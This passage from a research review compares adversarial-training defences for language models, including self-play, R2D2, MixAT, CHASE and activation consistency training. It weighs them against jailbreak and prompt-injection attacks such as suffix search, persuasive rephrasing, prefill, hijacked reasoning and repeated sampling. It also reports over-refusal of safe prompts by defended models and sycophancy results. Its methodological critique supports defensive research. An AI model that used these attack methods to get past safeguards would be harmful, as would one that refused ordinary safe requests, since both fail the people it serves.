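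Wang and colleagues removed harmful goals from the test set if they also appeared in training, although HarmBench was a source of goals for both. They did not train a matching defender on fixed data or against a frozen attacker. They compared their method with other published defences, and the closest rival, ACE-Safety, which averaged 3.5% on the same six attacks, also trains attacker and defender together. The study is therefore good evidence for giving self-play a memory, but it can't show whether self-play beats training on fixed attacks.

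The training goals are all harmful and a refusal earns the defender the full reward, so nothing in the game penalises refusing everything. The trained models refused about a quarter of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The other defences in the comparison refused 28% to 36%, but there is no figure for the original models, so we don't know how much of the over-refusal came from training. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

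When Wang and colleagues split the attacker and defender into separate models, average attack success on Qwen rose from 2.0% to 6.2%. They had expected a single model to be better at finding its own weaknesses. The result is evidence against the design of MAGIC and AdvGame, which use separate models. Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues argue that opposing goals interfere when they share parameters.

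Self-RedTeam provides some support for their view. Its Llama attacker refused 25% of the requests to write an attack, because the safety training affected both roles. The Qwen attackers almost never refused. The Llama defender still became safer. Whether to share parameters may depend on the base model, and no study has tested this across several methods.

### Why learning attackers repeat themselves

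A learning attacker can help only if it finds weaknesses that a fixed set misses, and reinforcement learning tends to narrow the search. It makes successful outputs more likely, so the attacker uses a successful tactic more often, earns more reward from it and uses it more often still. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible attacker chooses each attack x with probability

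q(x) ∝ q₀(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

where q₀ is the original model's probability and R is the reward. A small difference in reward can have an enormous effect. Self-RedTeam uses β = 0.01. At that value, a tactic that earns 0.1 more than another becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to where it started. With β = 0.1, AdvGame's value, the factor is only 2.7. MAGIC has no penalty at all. The reward scales differ between the methods and training stops long before it reaches this optimum, so these factors show only the direction of the pressure.

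If the defender is fixed, R never changes, so nothing pushes the attacker to try anything else. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks into 35 known tactics. GPT-4o assigned 86.3% of them to one tactic, which embeds the request in a detailed story or setting. The attacker also drifted away from the requests it was supposed to rewrite and kept returning to a few topics, such as disinformation campaigns.

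When the defender learns, it starts to refuse the attacker's most common tactic. The reward for that tactic falls, which makes other tactics relatively more rewarding. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the attacks. Liu and colleagues measure the variety of tactics as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution of tactics. This is the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker facing a fixed defender.

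That is an improvement, but 4.6 out of 35 is still narrow. Five tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacks. Measured by similarity in meaning, the attacks were only about 4% more varied than the attacker's were before training. Self-play therefore seems to have preserved the model's initial variety more than it created new kinds of attack.

Training against a defender that learns doesn't guarantee varied attacks either. Wen and colleagues tracked which tactics their attackers used over 300 training steps. An attacker that started as an ordinary chat model concentrated on a few tactics, especially invented scenarios that call for a decision, even though its defender was learning. An attacker that was first trained on example attacks used a wider range and began to combine tactics in ways not found in the examples. In this experiment, variety depended on starting with a good fixed set of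 attacks, so fixed data and learning attackers are partly complementary.

By the end of training, MAGIC's attacker also did no better than an untrained attacker against its own defender. It succeeded on 58.0% of 600 test requests to the original Qwen model, compared with 37.3% for the untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded on 9.0%, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. As in Self-RedTeam, the defender may have become robust or the attacker may have stopped producing new kinds of attack.

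It is less clear how much the variety of attacks matters for the defender. In Self-RedTeam, the version without private reasoning had the least varied attacks. Yet its defender let through fewer WildJailbreak attacks than the standard self-play defender on the smallest Qwen model (31.6% against 51.0%), and only slightly more on the two larger ones. The defender in that version also answered without reasoning, so the variety of attacks was not the only difference.

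Wang and colleagues report that their attacker's attacks were as varied as those of an attacker trained with an explicit reward for diversity. But their score measures how many phrases the attacks share, so an attacker could score well by wording the same tactic in many different ways.

### Judges and test prompts

All of these results depend on a judge, a model that decides whether an answer is harmful. MAGIC shows how much the choice of judge can affect the results. Wen and colleagues trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge and used it for most of their tests. When the original Qwen2.5-7B answered plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard rated 24.1% of the answers harmful and GPT-4o rated 25.6% harmful. After training, Qwen3Guard rated 1.9% harmful and GPT-4o rated 13.4% harmful.

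Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer scoring scale. But GPT-4o counted an attack as a success only if the answer got the worst possible score, and the two judges had almost agreed before training. A simpler explanation is that the defender learned partly to avoid harm and partly to satisfy Qwen3Guard.

Self-RedTeam has a milder form of this problem, because its training judge, WildGuard, also scored the WildJailbreak tests. The WildJailbreak gains over the original model held up under other groups' judges, but no other group has measured the gap between self-play and the defender-only control. AdvGame avoids the problem best of the four, since a Qwen model judged its training and GPT-4o judged its tests.

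Comparisons with other people's defences are weaker still. Circuit breakers, for example, change a model's internal representations so that the model breaks off harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues found no benefit, with attack success on HarmBench at 27.8% before and 28.9% after. Wang and colleagues found that circuit breakers reduced PAIR's success rate on the same model from 80.4% to 13.4%. The attacks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that only one group got the defence to work. Liu and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to which layers it targets. Controls within a single study are more trustworthy, though they also depend on tuning.

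The defenders are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and all of them were trained only on single chat messages, with no tools and no pressure. These experiments can't show whether a larger model would already recognise most disguised attacks, leaving a learning attacker less to add, or would make a much more inventive attacker.

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame also all train on WildJailbreak's plain prompts and get some of their most striking results on its disguised ones. The test attacks are new to the defender, but the subjects and style of the requests are familiar. The advantage of training against a learning attacker was usually smaller on DAN and HarmBench, which come from elsewhere. In MAGIC, even DAN was only partly new, because DAN prompts are a form of role-play and the attacker's warm-up included role-play among its tactics.

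WildJailbreak also contains a large set of ready-made disguised prompts for training, both harmful and harmless. The obvious control for self-play would be a defender trained on those prompts without an attacker, with the same rewards and number of steps. None of the main comparisons includes one. The nearest substitute is training against a frozen attacker, and its results were close enough to those of training against a learning attacker that the missing control could plausibly match self-play.

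## Transfer to kinds of attack left out of training

In those comparisons, many of the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. A stricter test is to train a defender on some families of attack, such as machine-optimised suffixes, and then attack it with families left out of training, such as persuasive rephrasings. If the left-out attacks succeed less often than before training, some protection has transferred.

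That alone doesn't show that the attacks in the training data were responsible. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words influence the next one. After training on plain harmful prompts, hand-written jailbreaks and suffix attacks together, the model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. After training on the plain prompts alone, it rejected 96.44%, with almost the same rate of over-refusal (10.32% against 10.08%). The model therefore gained nearly all its protection against jailbreaks without training on any. A good transfer study needs a control that goes through the same training without the attacks, and only some of the studies below have one.

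### R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced R2D2 together with a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. R2D2's attacker is GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin a particular harmful reply. Finding one suffix took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them as the model changes:

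1. Pick eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of the suffix search on each, against the current model.
3. Train the model to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 rounds, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The natural comparison is Zephyr-7B, which other developers built from the same base model without adversarial training. These are attack success rates on the benchmark's validation set:

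| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (suffixes, as in training) | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Plain request | 57.5% | 11.3% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 63.8% | 12.9% |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by mutation) | 72.5% | 16.3% |
| PAP (persuasive rephrasing) | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| PAIR | 57.5% | 48.8% |
| TAP | 61.3% | 56.3% |

R2D2 almost completely stopped the attack used in its training and did well against some others, but it barely affected the success of PAIR and TAP. The difference was seven requests out of 80 for PAIR and four for TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may have to include several different attacks.

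None of the attacks was more effective against R2D2 than against Zephyr. R2D2's weakness to persuasive rephrasing therefore looks like a failure to transfer rather than the kind of trade-off Tramèr and Boneh proved possible. The comparison is imperfect because Zephyr is a sister model, not the model R2D2 was trained from.

The protection also depended on the form of the request. With no attack, R2D2 complied with none of the self-contained harmful requests in the validation set. In the larger test set, it complied with about half of the requests that came with a supporting text, such as a profile of the voter a message was meant to mislead. Zephyr complied with 88% of them.

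R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model. The drop seems small, but it doesn't reflect the over-refusal found in later tests.

Training against suffixes can transfer better than this. *Snare* (2026) presents another defence aimed at suffix attacks. The defence cut the average success rate from 38% to 4% for hand-written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for an attack based on linguistic rewriting, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. PAIR was already much weaker against those models before the defence was added, so its result is hard to compare with R2D2's.

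### Changing the numbers behind the words

Continuous adversarial training avoids the slow search over words by attacking the embeddings, in nearly the same way as adversarial training for images. It moves the embeddings of a harmful prompt in ten small steps, each in the direction that makes a chosen harmful reply more likely. The total change to each token stays within about 5% to 10% of the typical size of an embedding. The model then learns to refuse when it receives the altered embeddings.

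Every attack that a user could type is therefore held out of training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that text attacks nonetheless became much less successful, on average, against all four small models tested, though PAIR still often worked against two of them. The whole process took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. The study also has the right control for one model, Gemma, which became no more robust after the same fine-tuning without the attacks.

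The paper also found that both methods partly taught models to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request was phrased as a polite question. Rephrasing harmful requests this way had the same effect. Although the attacks adapted during training, they were always built around a narrow set of sentences.

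### MixAT

*MixAT* rephrases a harmful request using one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. Half of the training batches use these rephrasings and half use the original requests, also with perturbed embeddings. The model therefore trains on perturbations around realistic jailbreaks as well as around blunt requests.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attack methods worked. "Safe answered" is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered. MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

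| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any | Safe answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| Continuous only | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| PAP only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| MixAT plus suffixes | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 |

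R2D2 and PAP-only training each nearly eliminated the attack they trained on, but the other's attack still worked more than half the time. An attacker who could try every attack did equally well against both. MixAT did far better than any of the three simpler methods. Its main weakness was GCG, which it had not trained on. Adding some suffix attacks to the training mix largely fixed this, but training cost nearly eight times as much and over-refusal increased.

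MixAT gave its best results on Zephyr. On Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models, the rate at which at least one attack worked fell to between 7.5% and 25%, but the models answered only 40% to 47% of the safe prompts, down from at least 98%. Some of that robustness probably comes from the models refusing more prompts in general.

PAP-only training also showed that training on one attack family can leave a model weaker against another (negative transfer), as the theory allowed. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% (7 of 40 requests) to 55% (22 of 40). That training run worked poorly in general, since PAP itself still succeeded 35% of the time.

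In a further experiment, the researchers computed all the attacks in advance on the untrained model. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The paper's main results give 15% instead of 12.5%.) The paraphrases come from predefined strategies and don't respond to the defender, so the share probably rose because the perturbations were aimed at a model that training had since changed. Updating the perturbations as the model changes therefore seems useful even when the attack never invents a new tactic.

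Rankings of these defences are unreliable across studies, however. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time against R2D2 and 42.5% against the continuously trained Zephyr. The earlier paper on continuous training found the reverse, with 40% against R2D2 and 10% against Zephyr. Both studies used 40 requests from the same benchmark. One possible reason for the difference is the chat template, the markers that frame each turn of a conversation, because the earlier paper found that R2D2's robustness depended heavily on using it.

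### Covering more of ordinary language

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining failures to the prompts that training starts from. Earlier methods focused on the inner search in the min-max formula and neglected the distribution D of prompts. A request in the past tense or in another language is ordinary text, but it may be far from anything in the training set.

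Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model to fill this gap. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere. Hu and colleagues gave it a harmful reply and had it generate prompts that could have led to that reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to defend, 1,600 in total. They then trained the model on these prompts with continuous perturbations.

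A theorem supports the approach:

|R_natural − R_diffusion| ≤ 2Mε

Each R is an average loss under attack, one over the prompts that naturally lead to harmful replies and the other over the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest size the loss can have, and ε measures how far apart the two sets of prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good enough diffusion model would therefore make training performance a reliable guide to performance on natural prompts. But the paper doesn't measure ε, and the researchers kept only the most effective 16 prompts in 1,000, so they trained on a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

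The results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours are below. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and "Any" again counts behaviours on which at least one attack worked.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any | Safe answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
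| MixAT plus suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The distributional method looks more than twice as robust as MixAT in the worst case, but all of that lead comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same procedure that generated the method's training prompts. The harmful topics in the test come from a different benchmark, but the distributional method had trained on this kind of attack and the other defences had not. On the remaining attacks, it did about as well as MixAT and continuous training. The main results also include no past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests motivated the work.

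The results on Qwen2.5-14B are similar. At least one attack worked on 18% of behaviours, compared with 75% for MixAT, and the share of safe prompts answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. The shares of safe prompts answered aren't comparable with those in *MixAT*, because the untrained Llama model answers 66% of safe prompts in one study and 98% in the other. MMLU scores barely changed on Llama and fell by 1.6 points on Qwen.

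Training only on diffusion prompts amounts to using a varied but fixed set of attacks. It protected well against other diffusion prompts and did better than the undefended model against GCG and PAIR, but it barely reduced the success of Best-of-N attacks. Continuous perturbations, which adapt during training, had the opposite strengths, so each method covered a weakness of the other.

Variety within the set also helped. Increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. With over-refusal held equal, the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness, while the 16 least effective gave 39%, less than a single good prompt did. All of these figures are for the diffusion attack itself.

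### Are new jailbreaks really new?

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks recombine skills from earlier ones. If people could instead keep inventing fundamentally new kinds of jailbreak forever, developers who added one kind at a time to training would never catch up.

They studied 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills that the attacks used and compressed them into a sparse dictionary, and language models wrote a readable description of each entry. Sparse dictionaries approximate each item as a combination of a few entries:

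attack ≈ w₁ × skill₁ + w₂ × skill₂ + … , with most of the weights w equal to zero

Dabas and colleagues tested whether a dictionary of skills from earlier attacks could explain later attacks that were not used to build it. They report that a few of these skills explained the unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

They then trained models on many combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. They report that this substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while keeping over-refusal low. Covering more skills was key to the improvement, and more data alone was not enough. This fits the evidence that narrow data is a bigger problem than fixed data.

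The steady improvement with dictionary size is weaker evidence than it seems. If a dictionary gains entries without losing any, its best explanation of any attack can only stay the same or improve, even if new jailbreaks have little in common with old ones. A better test would compare the dictionary with an equally large one built from unrelated text, or check whether the gains level off before the dictionary includes most of the attacks.

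A successful later attack that no small combination of earlier skills could reproduce would be direct evidence against the hypothesis. This test is only meaningful if the dictionary's entries are specific. An entry as broad as "rewording" would automatically cover past-tense requests, even though refusal training had failed to prepare several leading models for them. The selection of attacks also matters, because researchers build on each other's papers, and attacks from outside that literature may reuse fewer of the earlier skills.

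Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not lead to a complete defence. KataGo trained on many examples of the cyclic attack and still lost to new versions of it. A defender can fail to resist a new arrangement of old parts even when a person can recognise those parts.

### CHASE and its control

In CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues gave the attacker no jailbreak templates or examples, so it has to find useful skills by itself. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for getting past the defender and one for fulfilling the original request. The reward is therefore zero if the defender refuses, or if a rewrite gets past the defender by dropping the harmful goal.

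The paper claims that training on CHASE's attacks generalises better than training on fixed templates. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with attacks collected from PAIR instead. The table averages their results over two sets of requests. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how specific and convincing the harmful answers were, with refusals counting as 0, so they aren't attack success rates.

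| Test attack | No extra training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On the four attack methods that neither defender had trained on, the average score fell by 51% after training on CHASE's attacks and by 9% after training on PAIR's. This is good evidence that CHASE's attacks covered a wider range. But the control contains only one family of attacks, so it can't show that training on attacks found by reinforcement learning works better than training on a varied fixed set. CHASE's defender also trained on a fixed collection of attacks, so the result may be better evidence for the value of broad data than for an attacker that keeps adapting.

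The defender was still weakest against PAIR. On one of the two sets of requests, the defender and the original model both refused 11% of PAIR's prompts, though the defender's answers were less harmful. Stored PAIR attacks from a public benchmark never worked on the defender, so a test that used only those attacks would not have revealed the weakness.

Two more rounds of attack and defence brought PAIR's average score down to 0.25, so further training improved on the poor first-round result. The paper reports side effects for the first round only. The defender's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics, science and the humanities. It answered 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and just 8% of those set in a harmless game or story.

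### Transfer between different kinds of misbehaviour

All of these studies cover different ways of asking for harmful content. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested whether training against one kind of misbehaviour protects against another. Consistency training pairs each clean prompt with a version that adds something misleading, such as a user's wrong opinion. The model learns to treat the misleading version as it treats the clean one. The pairs are prepared in advance, so no attacker adapts during training.

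Some versions of the method train the model's answers directly, while others make its internal activity match across the two prompts. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B against one problem at a time and tested it on four. Lower is better throughout:

| Trained on | What training matches | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
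| Sycophancy | Internal activity | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | Answers | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | Answers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy score is relative to the untrained model. The jailbreak score is an attack success rate. The frustration score measures, from 0 to 10, the model's distress-like language while a user repeatedly rejects its answers. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and the score is the resulting increase in compliance.

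Jailbreak training cut sycophancy by more than half and nearly eliminated frustration, although the model had seen neither in training. Frustration training, however, raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues' explanation is that a frustrated model should stay calm and keep engaging, whereas a model asked for something dangerous should not keep engaging. They conclude that training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and can make the other worse when they need opposite corrections.

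This rule is sensible, but it doesn't explain everything in the table. If it held, jailbreak training and frustration training would harm each other, yet jailbreak training reduced frustration. Jailbreak training also didn't reduce jailbreaks (0.49 before and 0.51 after), so the improvements elsewhere can't come simply from a stronger habit of refusing. Sycophancy training may have increased frustration because of the method used, not the problem it targeted, since all the methods that match internal activity made frustration worse even when the training targeted frustration. Each row also describes only one training method on one model, and the explanation was fitted to the results afterwards.

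The rule does better at explaining why transfer between jailbreak families is usually positive or close to zero. Almost every jailbreak calls for the same correction, recognising the harmful request and declining it. How similar two attacks look to a person predicts transfer less reliably. TAP refines its prompts in much the same way as PAIR, but training on PAIR's attacks hardly helped against it, while MixAT's training on persuasive rephrasings helped against both. The breadth of the training attacks seems to matter more, as long as the right response stays the same. Under pressure the right response may change, because a model with a job to finish often has to refuse only one step and keep working.

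## Tests with a new attacker trained against the finished model

Held-out attacks are new to the finished model, but they were written earlier or refined against another model. If they fail, the model may be robust, or the attacks may miss its weaknesses. An attacker trained from scratch against the finished model searches for those weaknesses directly, so its failure is much better evidence of robustness.

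The attacker from self-play can't replace a new one in these tests. Paulus and colleagues found that AdvGame's defender held up fairly well against its own attacker, but they note that this is expected because the defender trained on that attacker's prompts. KataGo also beat every adversary it had trained against, then lost to new ones. Tests on existing benchmarks are still common. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, for example, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained an attacker and a defender together, then scored the defender on such benchmarks.

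### Attempts, access and judges

An attacker's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed science-fiction framing with a method that keeps rewriting the request. On the small model Vicuna-7B, rewriting's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and the fictional framing got one. When both were limited to five replies, rewriting's success rate was 50 points lower. Rewriting also ran one search in the second comparison instead of five in parallel, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

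Repeating a harmful request can elicit a harmful answer without any jailbreak. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain harmful requests when Nguyen and colleagues made each one once. When they repeated each one 100 times in the same words, a judge model found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this kind of resampling as a baseline that any new attack should beat.

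A success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many, because some requests are easier to break than others. Suppose attacks on two models each succeed on 1% of single attempts. In the first model, every request has a 1% chance of success. In the second, one request in 50 succeeds half the time and the rest never do. After 100 independent attempts at each request, the attacker has broken 63% of requests to the first model and 2% to the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by modelling each request's chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues against earlier reports that success follows a clean power law in the number of attempts. Because the right curve is still in dispute, it's safer to run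 many attempts than to extrapolate from a few.

Results also depend on whether the attacker sees only the model's replies, or also the probabilities behind them, or even the model's parameters. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, a frozen attacker succeeded more often when it could read each reply before writing the next attack than when it made independent attempts. The advantage was larger with more queries. Bayoumi and colleagues had found almost no benefit from reading replies, but their attacker had only ten attempts.

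Even a shared judge can favour one defence over another. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it flags as successes) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, it would report a break on 33% of requests after 40 attempts at each, even if the model were perfectly safe.

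### Activation consistency training

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained new attackers against two defences. Both defences are forms of consistency training, which Gautam and colleagues used against several kinds of misbehaviour. In Shah et al.'s version, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request and the altered prompt is a jailbreak for the same request.

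Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. The model learns to answer the jailbreak with the reasoning and reply that the original model wrote for the plain request. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity and minimises

average over pairs of Σ ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)‖²

where h is the activity of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The sum runs over every layer and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. There are only about six of these, mostly markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. ACT therefore shapes the model's state just before it starts to reason.

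For each model, both methods trained on the same set of about 100 pairs with jailbreaks from PAIR, plus 100 harmless prompts. The pairs didn't change during training, so neither defence had faced an attacker that was learning.

For each combination of model and defence, the researchers then trained a separate attacker, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. A session runs like this:

1. The attacker receives a harmful behaviour and three example jailbreaks.
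2. It writes a prompt, the defended model replies, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 1.
3. For four more rounds, the attacker sees its earlier prompts with the replies and scores, and tries again.
4. The best of the five scores becomes its reward for reinforcement learning.

The new attacker trained on 15 behaviours, making about 1,800 attempts. It was then tested on 85 other behaviours, with eight sessions of five rounds for each. A behaviour counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts scored at least 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent. The fresh-attacker figures combine the 15 training behaviours with the 85 others.

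| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Fresh: no defence | Fresh: ACT | Fresh: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15.3 |

On Qwen3-8B, ACT beats BCT on the fixed attacks and by a wider margin against the fresh attacker, which succeeded on none of the 85 new behaviours under ACT and 31% under BCT. On Phi-4-reasoning, the difference between the defences is within the margin of error on the fixed attacks, but ACT is clearly better against the fresh attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT has a small lead on the fixed attacks that disappears against the fresh attacker. The Gemma result is perhaps the best reason to run this kind of test, because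 a three-point gap on the fixed attacks became a 24-point gap against the fresh attacker.

The rise from 18.4% to 30% for BCT on Qwen3-8B doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's training. The fixed test seems to allow one attack per behaviour, while the test with the trained attacker allows 40, and there is no control with 40 fixed attacks. Comparisons between the defences within each test are more reliable.

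The attackers were also not very strong. On Qwen3-1.7B, the new attacker broke BCT less often than the fixed attacks did (36% versus 51%), even with 40 attempts. On Phi-4-reasoning, the new attacker broke BCT on 67% of the 15 behaviours it had trained on but only 6% of the others. A real attacker who wants one particular answer would train on that request, so the higher figure may be closer to the real risk. The attackers' starting examples were PAIR jailbreaks, like the defences' training data, so their attacks may have stayed close to what the defences had trained on. ACT's zeros are impressive, but the attacker had 7 billion parameters and a modest budget.

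ACT also outperformed BCT against a different kind of attack. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the original model had decided to comply. All five ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the BCT models complied. BCT probably makes refusal depend on the reasoning that normally precedes it, and an attacker can steer that reasoning.

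ACT also lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score more than BCT did, from 80.3% to 75.0%, compared with 79.3% for BCT. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so the score can't show whether ACT gained some of its robustness by refusing more harmless requests.

### The same defences against prompt injection

Shah and colleagues also used both methods to train models to resist prompt injection. The new attacker was smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters, but was trained on about 19,200 attempts. An attack succeeded if the reply began with a word the researchers had chosen in advance, and the attacker got eight tries at each test example.

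On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections from the benchmark AlpacaFarm worked 0.7% of the time against ACT and 2.5% against BCT. The new attacker, which had eight tries per example, succeeded on 59.3% of examples against ACT and 94.4% against BCT. The extra tries can't explain the increase, since eight independent tries with an average success rate of 2.5% would succeed on at most 18% of examples. On Gemma, the fixed injections worked 2.0% of the time against ACT and 3.1% against BCT, while the new attacker succeeded on at least 96% of examples against both defences.

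On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT on all three fixed benchmarks but worse against the fresh attacker, which broke BCT on 57.4% of examples and ACT on 37.0%. A developer who relied on the fixed benchmarks would therefore have chosen the defence that an adapting attacker beats more often. BCT did leave the model more useful. With BCT, the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task at least once in eight attempts on 68.5% of examples, compared with 39.8% with ACT.

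The same type of training on fixed pairs held up well against new jailbreaks but poorly against new injections. The injection attacker had about ten times as much training, which could fully explain the difference. Injections are also harder to defend against, because a model can safely refuse a jailbreak, but with an injection it has to do the user's task while ignoring the injected part of the text.

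### Fixed guards under adaptive attack

Filters around a model can also look more effective on fixed tests than against attacks that revise their prompts after reading the replies. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, September 2026) tested two filters on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash: Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens requests, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules that fit the request. With either filter, precomputed HarmBench attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, down from 26%. X-Teaming, which revises its prompts, still succeeded on 39.9% of behaviours with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor, compared with 50% without a filter. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also revises its prompts, succeeded on 97.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with SafeHarbor, compared with 98% without a filter.

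These attackers refined their prompts without any new training, and the guards don't involve refusal training of the model, so the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about fixed tests. The choice of model mattered more than the guard. Even with no guard, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 19.4% of behaviours against Kimi K3.

Le and colleagues' own defence writes a new safety rule after each successful attack and adds relevant rules to later prompts. It cut the success rates of the two adaptive attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 7.8% for X-Teaming and 17.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo. In a separate run on the model GLM-5.2, the researchers stopped the defence from learning new rules after 100 behaviours. X-Teaming's cumulative success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when learning continued. The frozen rules therefore kept most of the benefit, but they had been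 written in response to the same attacker and might work less well against a different one.

### Does this count against self-play?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for the majority. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that training on fixed attacks does not generalise.

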